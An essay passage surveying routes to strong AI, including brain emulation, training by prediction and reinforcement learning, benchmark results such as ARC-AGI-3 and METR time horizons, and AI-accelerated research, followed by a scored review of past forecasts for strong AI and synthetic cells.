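The most literal route to strong AI is to copy a brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, describes how this could be done. The builders would preserve a brain, slice it thinly, image the slices, trace every neuron and connection, model each one mathematically, and run the combined model on a computer. They would need to understand cells, but not have a theory of thought.

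Biologists have made progress in tracing how neurons connect. They published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024), Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped a fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) then simulated the fly's network with very simple model neurons, and correctly predicted which cells respond to sugar and help to start feeding. But a wiring diagram omits much of what determines how strongly one cell affects another, and how that changes with experience. Nobody has yet built a simulation that does everything the roundworm does, although its wiring was published four decades ago.

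A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. In 2024, Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues reported that images of one cubic millimetre of human cortex took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, images of a whole brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take up about 1.7 billion terabytes, and the cells would still have to be traced. These figures do not make copying a brain impossible, but it is much further off than the other routes to human-level ability.

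### Prediction, then reward

Current systems begin as networks whose weights are random numbers. Engineers break an enormous quantity of text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next one. Its error, or *loss*, over T tokens is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

If the network gave the correct token a 50 per cent chance, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. If it gave 10 per cent, the token adds 2.30. Backpropagation calculates how the loss would change with each weight w, and the training program adjusts them all slightly to reduce it:

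w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. The program repeats this step over trillions of tokens. Nobody programs in rules of grammar or facts about chemistry, but a network that has learned them predicts better.

The improvement is regular enough to forecast. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss of many models to a formula in the number of weights N and of training tokens D:

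L ≈ 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Doubling both numbers takes about four times the computing and lowers the loss to 1.89, which raises the typical probability assigned to the correct token from about 14.4 to 15.1 per cent. Useful abilities have appeared as small gains like this accumulated, but the formula does not predict which abilities will appear or when.

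Training by prediction produces a network that continues text plausibly. Reinforcement learning then makes it better at reaching goals. If a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and a checking program finds two correct, scoring 1 for success and 0 for failure gives an average of 0.25. Training then makes the two successes more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the six failures less likely, in proportion to 0.25. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a version of this method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One of its models improved from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent on a mathematics competition. It also began to write longer solutions and recheck its steps, without first being shown worked examples of such reasoning.

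Companies now publish little about how they train their models. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, credits GPT-6 Astra to "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Pre-training is the prediction stage, and alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend.

Large language models resemble bottom-up engineering in their architecture, but less so in their training. Bedau noted in 2003 that connectionist networks share the decentralised architecture of artificial life. The units are simple, each responds only to its inputs, and nobody specified how the whole network would write a sonnet or fix a program. But training adjusts the entire network to reduce a single loss, and backpropagation calculates every weight's correction from the final output, whereas the artificial-life program Tierra had no such target. The network also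 learns from text written by people who could already think, so it does not have to discover everything for itself as evolving organisms did.

Little of this needed a theory of cognition. The artificial neuron came from an idea about the brain, and reinforcement learning came partly from psychologists' work on how animals learn. Beyond that, engineers did not have to explain understanding or memory before building systems that answer questions and recall facts. In 1990, Farmer and Belin described tasks that they said nobody knew how to program. Software now does much of this, though hardly anyone can explain in detail how. Brooks expected AI and artificial life to advance together. The evidence so far is against this, since the most capable AI systems have no metabolism, no offspring and usually no body.

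### Games without instructions

The clearest recent measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It is a set of small turn-based games with no stated rules or goal. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it, and is scored on how few actions this takes. Human testers could solve every game, while the best model at the time of release scored about 0.5 per cent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, also scored below 1 per cent. After analysing 160 of their runs, the foundation attributed these scores to three systematic kinds of error.

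Scores then rose very fast, but they depend on the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, a model keeps only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, which uses features designed by the model's developer, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much these features affect scores.

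| Results | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best model at release | 0.5% | – |
| Before September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December results from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises this comparison because the two models used different harnesses. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, is still a very large gain.

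With the adapter, Astra at its highest setting needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. Astra also wrote its own compact notation for the objects and rules of each game. Yet ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, and points out that the games, unlike most of life, are deterministic and have fixed goals.

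Landgrebe and Smith also object to benchmarks more generally, because models train on so much of the web that they may have already seen the questions. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, which found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Leading models scored over 70 per cent on that test but roughly 23 per cent on a successor built from unpublished code, though Landgrebe and Smith grant that the successor's problems were also harder. The foundation keeps the games behind the ARC-AGI-3 scores out of general circulation, so memory is a poor explanation of those scores. But a company could still train its models on the public games, or on thousands of similar ones, and get a score that overstates how well they handle truly unfamiliar tasks.

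### Tasks that take people hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve to each model's success rate:

p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If *h* is 16 hours and β is 1, the model completes 80 per cent of tasks that take a person four hours. A 16-hour horizon does not mean that the model works unattended for that long, or that it can do everything a person does in two working days.

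METR's January 2026 table put the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, at one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and a little over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from late that year. In the spring, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above that were unreliable. The test set had too few long tasks. If a model completes nearly all the tasks, its horizon lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. With only five very long tasks, for instance, one lucky success raises the measured success rate on them by 20 percentage points. Adding long tasks is expensive because it means paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on each.

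In November 2026 METR tried to fix the measure. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

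This unevenness fits the way the models learn. Reinforcement learning depends on scoring a model's output. A program can check a proof or code in seconds, but nobody can score a new research direction until months later. In mathematics, where checking is easiest, the results have been spectacular. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, reports in *AI #196* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic later used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, so mathematicians mainly have to check that the formal statement matches Riemann's hypothesis.

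AI models have done less well at ordinary office work. The research institute Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Weak judgement is less of an obstacle to strong AI if AI systems can do the research needed to fix it. The idea of *recursive self-improvement* is that better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI sooner, and the cycle repeats until it needs no human researchers.

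OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives internal estimates of the share of research tasks that agents completed alone. Between March and October, that share rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one. OpenAI concludes that people remain central.

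A success rate of 46 per cent implies a time horizon of around three hours on OpenAI's everyday research, compared with at least 16 hours on METR's tasks for a model tested that spring. The comparison is rough because the two organisations chose and timed their tasks differently. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses similar data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks favour neat tasks and greatly overstate what models do in practice, and that the gap is widening. His criticism is a good reason not to infer effects on jobs directly from METR's horizons. But OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months, so models are getting better at real work too.

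METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot tested only one task, and models are strongest at tasks like this one, where the result is easy to measure.

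Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises METR's investigation of Anthropic, which was published the same month with parts blacked out. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion about bottlenecks because Anthropic had that analysis removed from the public version. The estimate also relies on unreleased models. Mowshowitz accepts that someone judging by public models alone could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

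Doubling the speed of research is a large effect, but it falls short of a self-sustaining loop. If AI does a share *p* of the work *k* times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, research as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If agents did half the work instantly, research would go only twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, they would have to take over at least 90 per cent of it, including the choice of what to try next, where they were weakest in METR's tests. Later improvements may also be harder to find than earlier ones. In a self-sustaining loop, the speed-up would keep growing from one generation of models to the next without a matching increase in staff and chips. A single estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up, with a range from 1.3 to 3, cannot establish such a trend, but it makes the possibility much harder to dismiss than it was a year earlier.

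### Whether an idea is still missing

Many people at the leading companies think that present methods need only extending. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI's abilities have risen smoothly for years while public opinion about them swung back and forth. Predictions that progress would hit a barrier have also done badly. The winner of ARC Prize's 2025 contest scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize afterwards announced on its website, "New ideas still needed." A year later the winning system reached 91.25 per cent using open-source AI and no internet access, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners.

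That history does not settle the matter, because new ideas may have raised the score. Faisal credits the progress to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt while they work on a puzzle. Case and Danger found that AlexNot and the neural system that won in 2025 scored 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard when combined, higher than either had scored alone. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems was also an addition to training by prediction. If every new idea that works counts as an extension of present methods, no result could show that those methods were insufficient.

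In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, argued that an intelligent machine needs something AI still lacks, a model of the world that lets it foresee the results of its actions and plan. He doubted that a machine could get one by predicting every detail of its data, since most details, such as the exact motion of the leaves on a tree, are unpredictable and irrelevant. He proposed converting the present *x* and the future *y* into abstract summaries s(x) and s(y), and training a predictor P to reduce the distance between P(s(x)) and s(y). The summaries can then omit irrelevant details. However, if every input had the same summary, prediction would be perfect but useless, so the training must include some way to prevent that.

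Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 challenges LeCun's view, because the model worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and planned with them, and it came from a company that relies on prediction and reinforcement learning. He could fairly answer that a small grid with exact rules lacks the unpredictable detail of a kitchen or a research programme. I think the evidence now favours present methods for work that a machine can check, but leaves the question open for other work.

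People who think present methods are enough to reach strong AI would have to admit they were wrong if several more generations of larger models kept improving at code and mathematics but still designed no test that METR's staff wanted to use. It would also count against their view if OpenAI's figures for long research tasks stopped improving despite much more computing power, or if a system built on different principles, such as LeCun's, overtook the large models at a fraction of the cost.

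LeCun's side would be wrong if a network trained by prediction and reinforcement learning, without anything like his abstract predictor, could run an unfamiliar household or learn a new profession from about as much experience as a person needs. An early test will be ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to release in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. Its results will count as evidence only if both sides say beforehand which changes to the training method they would regard as a new idea.

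## How past forecasts have fared

People have been forecasting dates for strong AI since 1950, and for artificial life since at least 1990. Many of those dates have passed. Checking the forecasts takes care, as judging results on the ARC-AGI-4 benchmark will, because unless people agree in advance on what would count as success, each side can choose a standard afterwards that favours its view.

### How to score a forecast

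A forecast can be scored only if it states a date, a criterion that outsiders can check, and any condition it depends on. Farmer and Belin thought it likely that someone would "eventually" create a computer virus with a robust ability to evolve. They gave no date, so no number of years without such a virus could prove them wrong.

Alan Turing was more exact in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He expected that in about fifty years a computer with storage for about a billion binary digits could converse so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling it from a person after five minutes. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, shorten this to a 30 per cent pass rate by 2000. No program came close by then. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported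 that questioners took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute tests when it was instructed to play a particular character. Turing was therefore about a quarter of a century too early. He was right about the storage, since a billion binary digits is 125 megabytes, an ordinary amount of memory for a home computer in 2000, but nobody knew how to write the program.

Once the date, criterion and condition are clear, there are four possible results:

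- a hit, if the thing happens by the date;
- a miss, if the condition held and the date passed without it;
- void, if the condition failed;
- open, if the date has not yet come.

A forecast that is still open has neither failed nor succeeded. A forecast of fifty to a hundred years can't be refuted by a late arrival until the hundredth year has passed. A forecast of "at least twenty years" sets no latest date, so only an arrival within twenty years would refute it.

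Whether a forecast has come true can depend on small differences in the criterion. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. One has already passed by Turing's five-minute standard. But in 2002 Kurzweil made a bet on this prediction with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, and their rules call for two-hour interviews, a far harder test.

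Some forecasters give a probability instead of a flat prediction. Someone who gave an event a 30 per cent chance was not wrong just because it didn't happen. The usual measure is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 90 per cent to something that never happens scores 0.81, while one who says 50 per cent about everything always scores 0.25. A single score means little, but the average over many forecasts shows whether someone is worth listening to.

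### Farmer and Belin's record

Farmer and Belin's paper is unusual in giving dates for several forecasts on different subjects, so readers can check which kinds they got right.

| Forecast made in 1990 | Outcome so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing the whole human genome is "quite possible" by 2000 | Draft in 2000, finished version in 2003, last gaps in 2022 | Hit or near miss |
| Reading and altering genomes becomes relatively easy in the twenty-first century | Both are now routine | Hit |
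| Computing power grows a thousandfold every twenty years | It grew at least that fast | Hit |
| Computers match the raw power of the brain by about 2025 | They did so earlier, on most estimates | Hit |
| Artificial life fully emerges by mid-century, if a few breakthroughs are enough | Not yet | Open |
| A new class of organisms emerges within 50 to 100 years, so between 2040 and 2090 | Not yet | Open |

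The genome forecast was bold, because the public Human Genome Project was planning to finish in 2005. In June 2000 the project and Craig Venter's company, Celera, announced a working draft with many gaps. The project declared the sequence finished in 2003, but that version still left out about 8 per cent of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not read. Another group completed those in 2022. Farmer and Belin had written only that people would be "able to" sequence the genome, which counts in their favour.

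They forecast a thousandfold increase in computer power every twenty years, a doubling roughly every two years, but did not say which computers they meant. If the measure is the number of transistors on a chip, they were almost exactly right. Intel's 486 had 1.2 million in 1989, and Nvidia's Blackwell, which joins two pieces of silicon, had 208 billion in 2024. That is about 170,000 times as many after 35 years, and their rate predicts about 178,000 (1000^(35/20)). The largest supercomputers grew much faster. The fastest machine in June 1993 performed about 60 billion calculations a second, and the fastest in June 2013 performed about 34 quadrillion, more than half a million times as many, partly because governments paid for machines with millions of processors.

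For the brain, Farmer and Belin multiplied two rough figures:

10¹⁰ neurons × 100 bits per second = 10¹² bits per second

They thought that computers would reach this trillion bits a second by about 2025, although a few lines earlier they had given 2030. They also admitted that the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000. This matters much less than it seems to. If the brain is really *k* times as powerful as they assumed, the date moves by

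20 × log(k) / log(1000) years

If computers fall short by a factor of *k* = 1000, the delay is exactly twenty years, because they need one more thousandfold increase to catch up. Correcting the brain's neuron count alone, from 10 billion to about 86 billion, delays the date by only six years.

The estimated date is much more sensitive to the growth rate. Reaching the target in 2025 takes between 17 and 18 doublings from 1990. If computers had doubled in power every three years instead of every two, the date would have moved to about 2042, even with the same estimate of the brain.

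The hardware arrived earlier than forecast. By 2008 some graphics cards for home computers could do a trillion calculations a second. Joseph Carlsmith, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), concluded that 10¹⁵ calculations a second would more likely than not be enough. That is about a thousand times Farmer and Belin's figure, though the two aren't directly comparable, because theirs counts bits and his counts calculations on long numbers. Since 2022 a single Nvidia H100 chip has been able to do 10¹⁵ calculations a second at low precision.

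Farmer and Belin suspected that software would limit artificial life more severely than computing power. They thought the computers of their time might already be powerful enough to simulate the essential information processing of a bacterium. They were right that a lack of understanding, of both software and genes, would be a greater obstacle than a lack of equipment. Computers can now do at least a million times as much as those of 1990, and biologists can order DNA by post, yet no program or synthetic cell meets the paper's criterion of being alive "under any reasonable definition of the word". SpudCell, the closest attempt in chemistry, depends on its makers for ribosomes and cannot evolve by itself.

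Their forecast of artificial life remains open because the earliest date in their main range is still well over a decade away. The absence of such organisms in 2026 therefore doesn't make it a failure. Their successful forecasts about genomes and chips are not evidence that they were right about life, since those forecasts extended trends that anyone could measure.

### Deadlines for a synthetic cell

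In August 2007 an Associated Press story, published in the Los Angeles Times as *The first cell of synthetic life may be just 3 years away*, reported that experts expected someone to announce a synthetic cell within three to ten years. Mark Bedau, the philosopher whose reviews of artificial life were mentioned earlier, was helping to run ProtoLife, a company in Venice trying to make one. He listed three hurdles: a membrane that could multiply, a genetic system that could reproduce and mutate, and a metabolism that turned raw materials into energy.

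The last date in that forecast was August 2017, and nobody had cleared all three hurdles by then. Nobody has yet, since SpudCell has no metabolic genes. Venter's team announced a bacterium with a synthetic genome in May 2010, a few months before the earliest date, but they put the genome into an existing cell, and the forecast was about making life "from scratch". Bedau was too cautious about how long the first such cells would last. Borenstein (2007), a longer version of the same report, quotes him as saying that they would be so weak that keeping them alive for an hour would be a huge achievement. SpudCell is not alive, but with regular feeding its populations lasted about 60 hours.

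Venter's deadlines slipped repeatedly. In July 2007 *First artificial life 'within months'* (Highfield, 2007) reported that scientists could soon create a new life form. That October the Guardian expected an announcement within weeks, possibly the following Monday. According to National Geographic's *Talking to Craig Venter*, the team had recently seemed to be months away. In August 2009 Venter said that "assuming we don't make any errors" his team should have the first synthetic species by the end of the year (quoted in Discover's *Synthetic Life By the Year's End?*). In March 2010 Khan (2010), in *Whatever happened to "synthetic life"?*, complained of having heard "wait 6 months" for two years. The J. Craig Venter Institute (2010) announced the synthetic cell on 20 May.

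The 2009 forecast was less than five months late. Strictly, it was void, because it came with the condition "assuming we don't make any errors" and the team did make one. Daniel Gibson and colleagues wrote in their 2010 paper on the cell that one missing base pair, out of more than a million, had disabled an essential gene and delayed them by many weeks. But such a condition is nearly worthless, since every large project has errors and the forecaster can always blame one. It's fairer to say that Venter was slightly late and succeeded in what he had set out to do. Whether that was creating life is a separate question, and Jim Collins, a synthetic biologist quoted by Winerman in *Researchers Build First Synthetic Cell*, said that it was not.

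Jack Szostak was trying to build something harder, a simple cell that would grow, divide and evolve without any of the protein machinery of modern organisms. In the 2007 report he predicted that within six months scientists would show that the membrane was "not a big problem". His group published much of that evidence in 2008 and 2009, a little later than he had predicted. In 2014, according to HuffPost's *A Second Nobel for Jack Szostak*, he told a festival audience that his laboratory would probably create life within three years, and within five at the latest. His colleague Dimitar Sasselov thought it would take five years.

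When Mazur (2014) asked Szostak about his forecast a few weeks later, in *An Interview with Jack Szostak*, he said he might have been feeling optimistic that day. He also added a condition the audience had not heard. He was assuming that the laboratory would start with the chemical building blocks, not that anyone would have explained how they formed on the early Earth. The unsolved problem was getting RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, to copy itself without enzymes. The building blocks fall apart in water, so something has to keep recharging them.

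The deadline passed in 2019. By then Szostak's laboratory had published what looked like an important part of the answer, a small protein fragment that helped copy RNA. A new member of the group later could not reproduce the result, and Szostak retracted the paper. In 2019 he said in Harvard Magazine's *Jack Szostak pursues the biggest questions on Earth* that a few hard problems remained and that everything would "hopefully" be solved in a couple of years. Nobody has yet announced an evolving cell of the kind he described. When SpudCell appeared in 2026, Quanta Magazine quoted him on what it still lacked.

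Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which takes work and money, from "insight", which takes an idea that nobody has had. People estimate grind fairly well. The difference between Venter and Szostak fits this distinction. Venter's team had already moved a natural genome between species and assembled a synthetic one, and it knew the remaining steps. Szostak knew what he needed but not whether any chemistry would provide it.

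Recent forecasts by people building synthetic cells are more cautious. Kate Adamala, who led the work on SpudCell, told Live Science that replacing petrochemicals with biology on an industrial scale was probably at least a couple of decades away. The physicist Tom Robinson, who has joined the organisation developing SpudCell, gave no date but told Science News that researchers were still "quite far" from a working synthetic cell.

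### Dates for strong AI

The best-known failed forecast is by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work that a man can do". That was a demanding criterion, and machines still could not meet it four decades after the 1985 deadline. In 1957 he had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997.

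Other forecasters got their dates by extending a curve. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal mining, predicted in 1909 that the rate of technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. This could be true only as a figure of speech, because steady doubling never reaches infinity. A formula such as C/(T − t) grows without limit as the time *t* approaches a particular date T, but that date is built into the choice of formula.

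Later writers used the name Singularity for the point when technology would advance too fast for people to follow. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the range has not yet passed. Neither has Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, the mid-2040s, nor the period from 2010 to 2040 in which de Garis estimated that machines far more intelligent than people might be feasible.

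Famous forecasts can mislead, because people remember the most embarrassing ones. Armstrong and Sotala therefore used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, made from 1950 onwards, of which 95 gave some timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the year to which the predictor gave a 50 per cent chance, if there was one, and the midpoint of any range. For a survey, he used the median expert's estimate. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about AI slightly below or above human level.

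The predictions often differed by fifty years. In about a third of them, the predicted date was 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. That is near enough to make the work seem important, but far enough away that the predictor may have retired by then. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found it wrong. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

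Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts predicted no differently from anyone else, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their data had no column recording who was an expert. They had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning unexplained expert judgement. Kurzweil, Moravec and Rodney Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison because they gave reasons for some predictions and not for others. Armstrong and Sotala agreed this was an error, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them.

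| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups were small, but the people trying to build general AI were the most optimistic. One explanation is that optimists are more likely to choose that work. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published, but it still considers AI predictions "potentially fairly informative".

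A 1972 survey supports the point about print. The computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 British and American researchers when human-level AI would arrive, and most did not expect it by 2014. They were right, but Armstrong and Sotala count the whole survey as one prediction in their data, which gives it the same weight as a single enthusiast's forecast.

Armstrong and Sotala also compared current predictions with 15 that had already failed, and found that they looked much alike. This is weaker evidence against the current predictions than it seems. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed had necessarily failed, and the other 80 were still open. The failed predictions also had to be fairly short-range, because one made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if its date was less than 22 years away. The study is good evidence that the predictions could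 not all be right, but it can't show how many of the open ones are wrong.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement. Farmer and Belin's hardware forecasts are a good example of the second point.

### What forecasters expect now

A large survey avoids the bias towards people who like to publish predictions, though the answers depend on the question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. They asked some when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. They asked others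 when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*, and the 50 per cent date was 2116, 69 years later. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. The forecast for tasks had also changed since the previous year's survey, which put the date at 2060. Because the answers vary this much with the wording and the year, they do not support a confident date.

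The Forecasting Research Institute published a newer survey in June 2026, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming it did arrive by then, the median expert put the date at 2050, and the superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, put it at 2047. Because the experts' date depends on that assumption, it implies only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80 per cent chance for the century.

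Users of the forecasting website Metaculus give earlier dates, but they are answering different questions. In July 2026 their combined forecast for "weakly general AI" was August 2028. This requires a single system to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on two written tests and learn an old video game. Their forecast for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, and its requirements include passing a two-hour Turing test and assembling a complicated model car. A machine could meet all of these requirements and still be unable to do many jobs.

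### When forecasters were too slow

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, told Wired that it might take ten more years for a computer to beat a top player without a handicap. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, less than two years later.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest that paid skilled forecasters to predict how AI would do on several tests by June 2022. They greatly underestimated progress on one test and slightly overestimated it on another. On a set of competition mathematics problems, where the best model scored about 7 per cent in 2021, they expected about 13 per cent and the result was 50. On recognising pictures subtly altered to make the program misidentify them, they expected about 70 per cent and the result was 67.

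In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The superforecasters' median date was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Their Brier scores on this question, where lower is better, were 0.95 and 0.84. Knowing the field helped the experts here, but a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25, far better than either group.

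Artificial life researchers simulated the minimal cell about 75 years sooner than an estimate made in 2000 had implied, by choosing a less detailed method. Forecasters can predict dates that are too late because they assume a task must be done the way they know.

### What missed dates imply

If human-level AI arrives in 2060, every forecast of an earlier date will have failed, just as it would if human-level AI never arrived. Simon's failed forecast is therefore not evidence that strong AI will never arrive rather than arrive late. The early success at the Olympiad is evidence about mathematics, and it raises the odds of other abilities only so far as they depend on similar methods, so it doesn't show that strong AI will arrive soon.

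The years without strong AI are themselves a little evidence against it, and it is possible to work out how much. Suppose that a person in 1965 gave a probability L to its arriving after today and N to its never arriving. Since it has not come yet, the probability they should now give to its ever arriving is

L / (L + N)

Suppose someone was 90 per cent sure that strong AI would eventually arrive, with 20 points of that on dates before today and 70 on later dates. Since it hasn't arrived, they should now be 70/80, or 87.5 per cent, sure. Someone equally sure at the start who put 85 points before today and 5 after should now be only 5/15, or about 33 per cent, sure. Missed deadlines should therefore lower confidence much more among people who relied on an early date than among those who never claimed to know the date. The same calculation works for artificial life.

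Past forecasts have been both too early and too late, which is a reason to widen new ones at both ends. Moving every date later because Simon was too early would have made the forecasts for Go and the Olympiad, which were already too late, even worse. A wide range is hard to reconcile with any claim that a development is inevitable by a particular date. Such a claim means the development would arrive by then whatever course we took, and nobody can be certain of that if informed people disagree by decades about the course we are actually on.

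Even the most successful forecasts in this record were conditional. Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. The growth in computing power did well on this test, but it seemed to need the absence of major catastrophes and a market economy in which companies kept paying for better chips.

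## Whether profit and competition force the outcome

The argument for inevitability has two premises: somebody will keep paying for artificial life and strong AI, as companies did for better chips, and nobody can stop everyone who wants to build them. Both are about people, so the evidence comes mostly from economics and history.

### The case from incentives

Matthew Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give the most forceful recent defence of both premises in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that physical limits and economic incentives settle which technologies people develop, and in roughly what order. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the bottom. The three have a stake in these premises, because they founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate every job.

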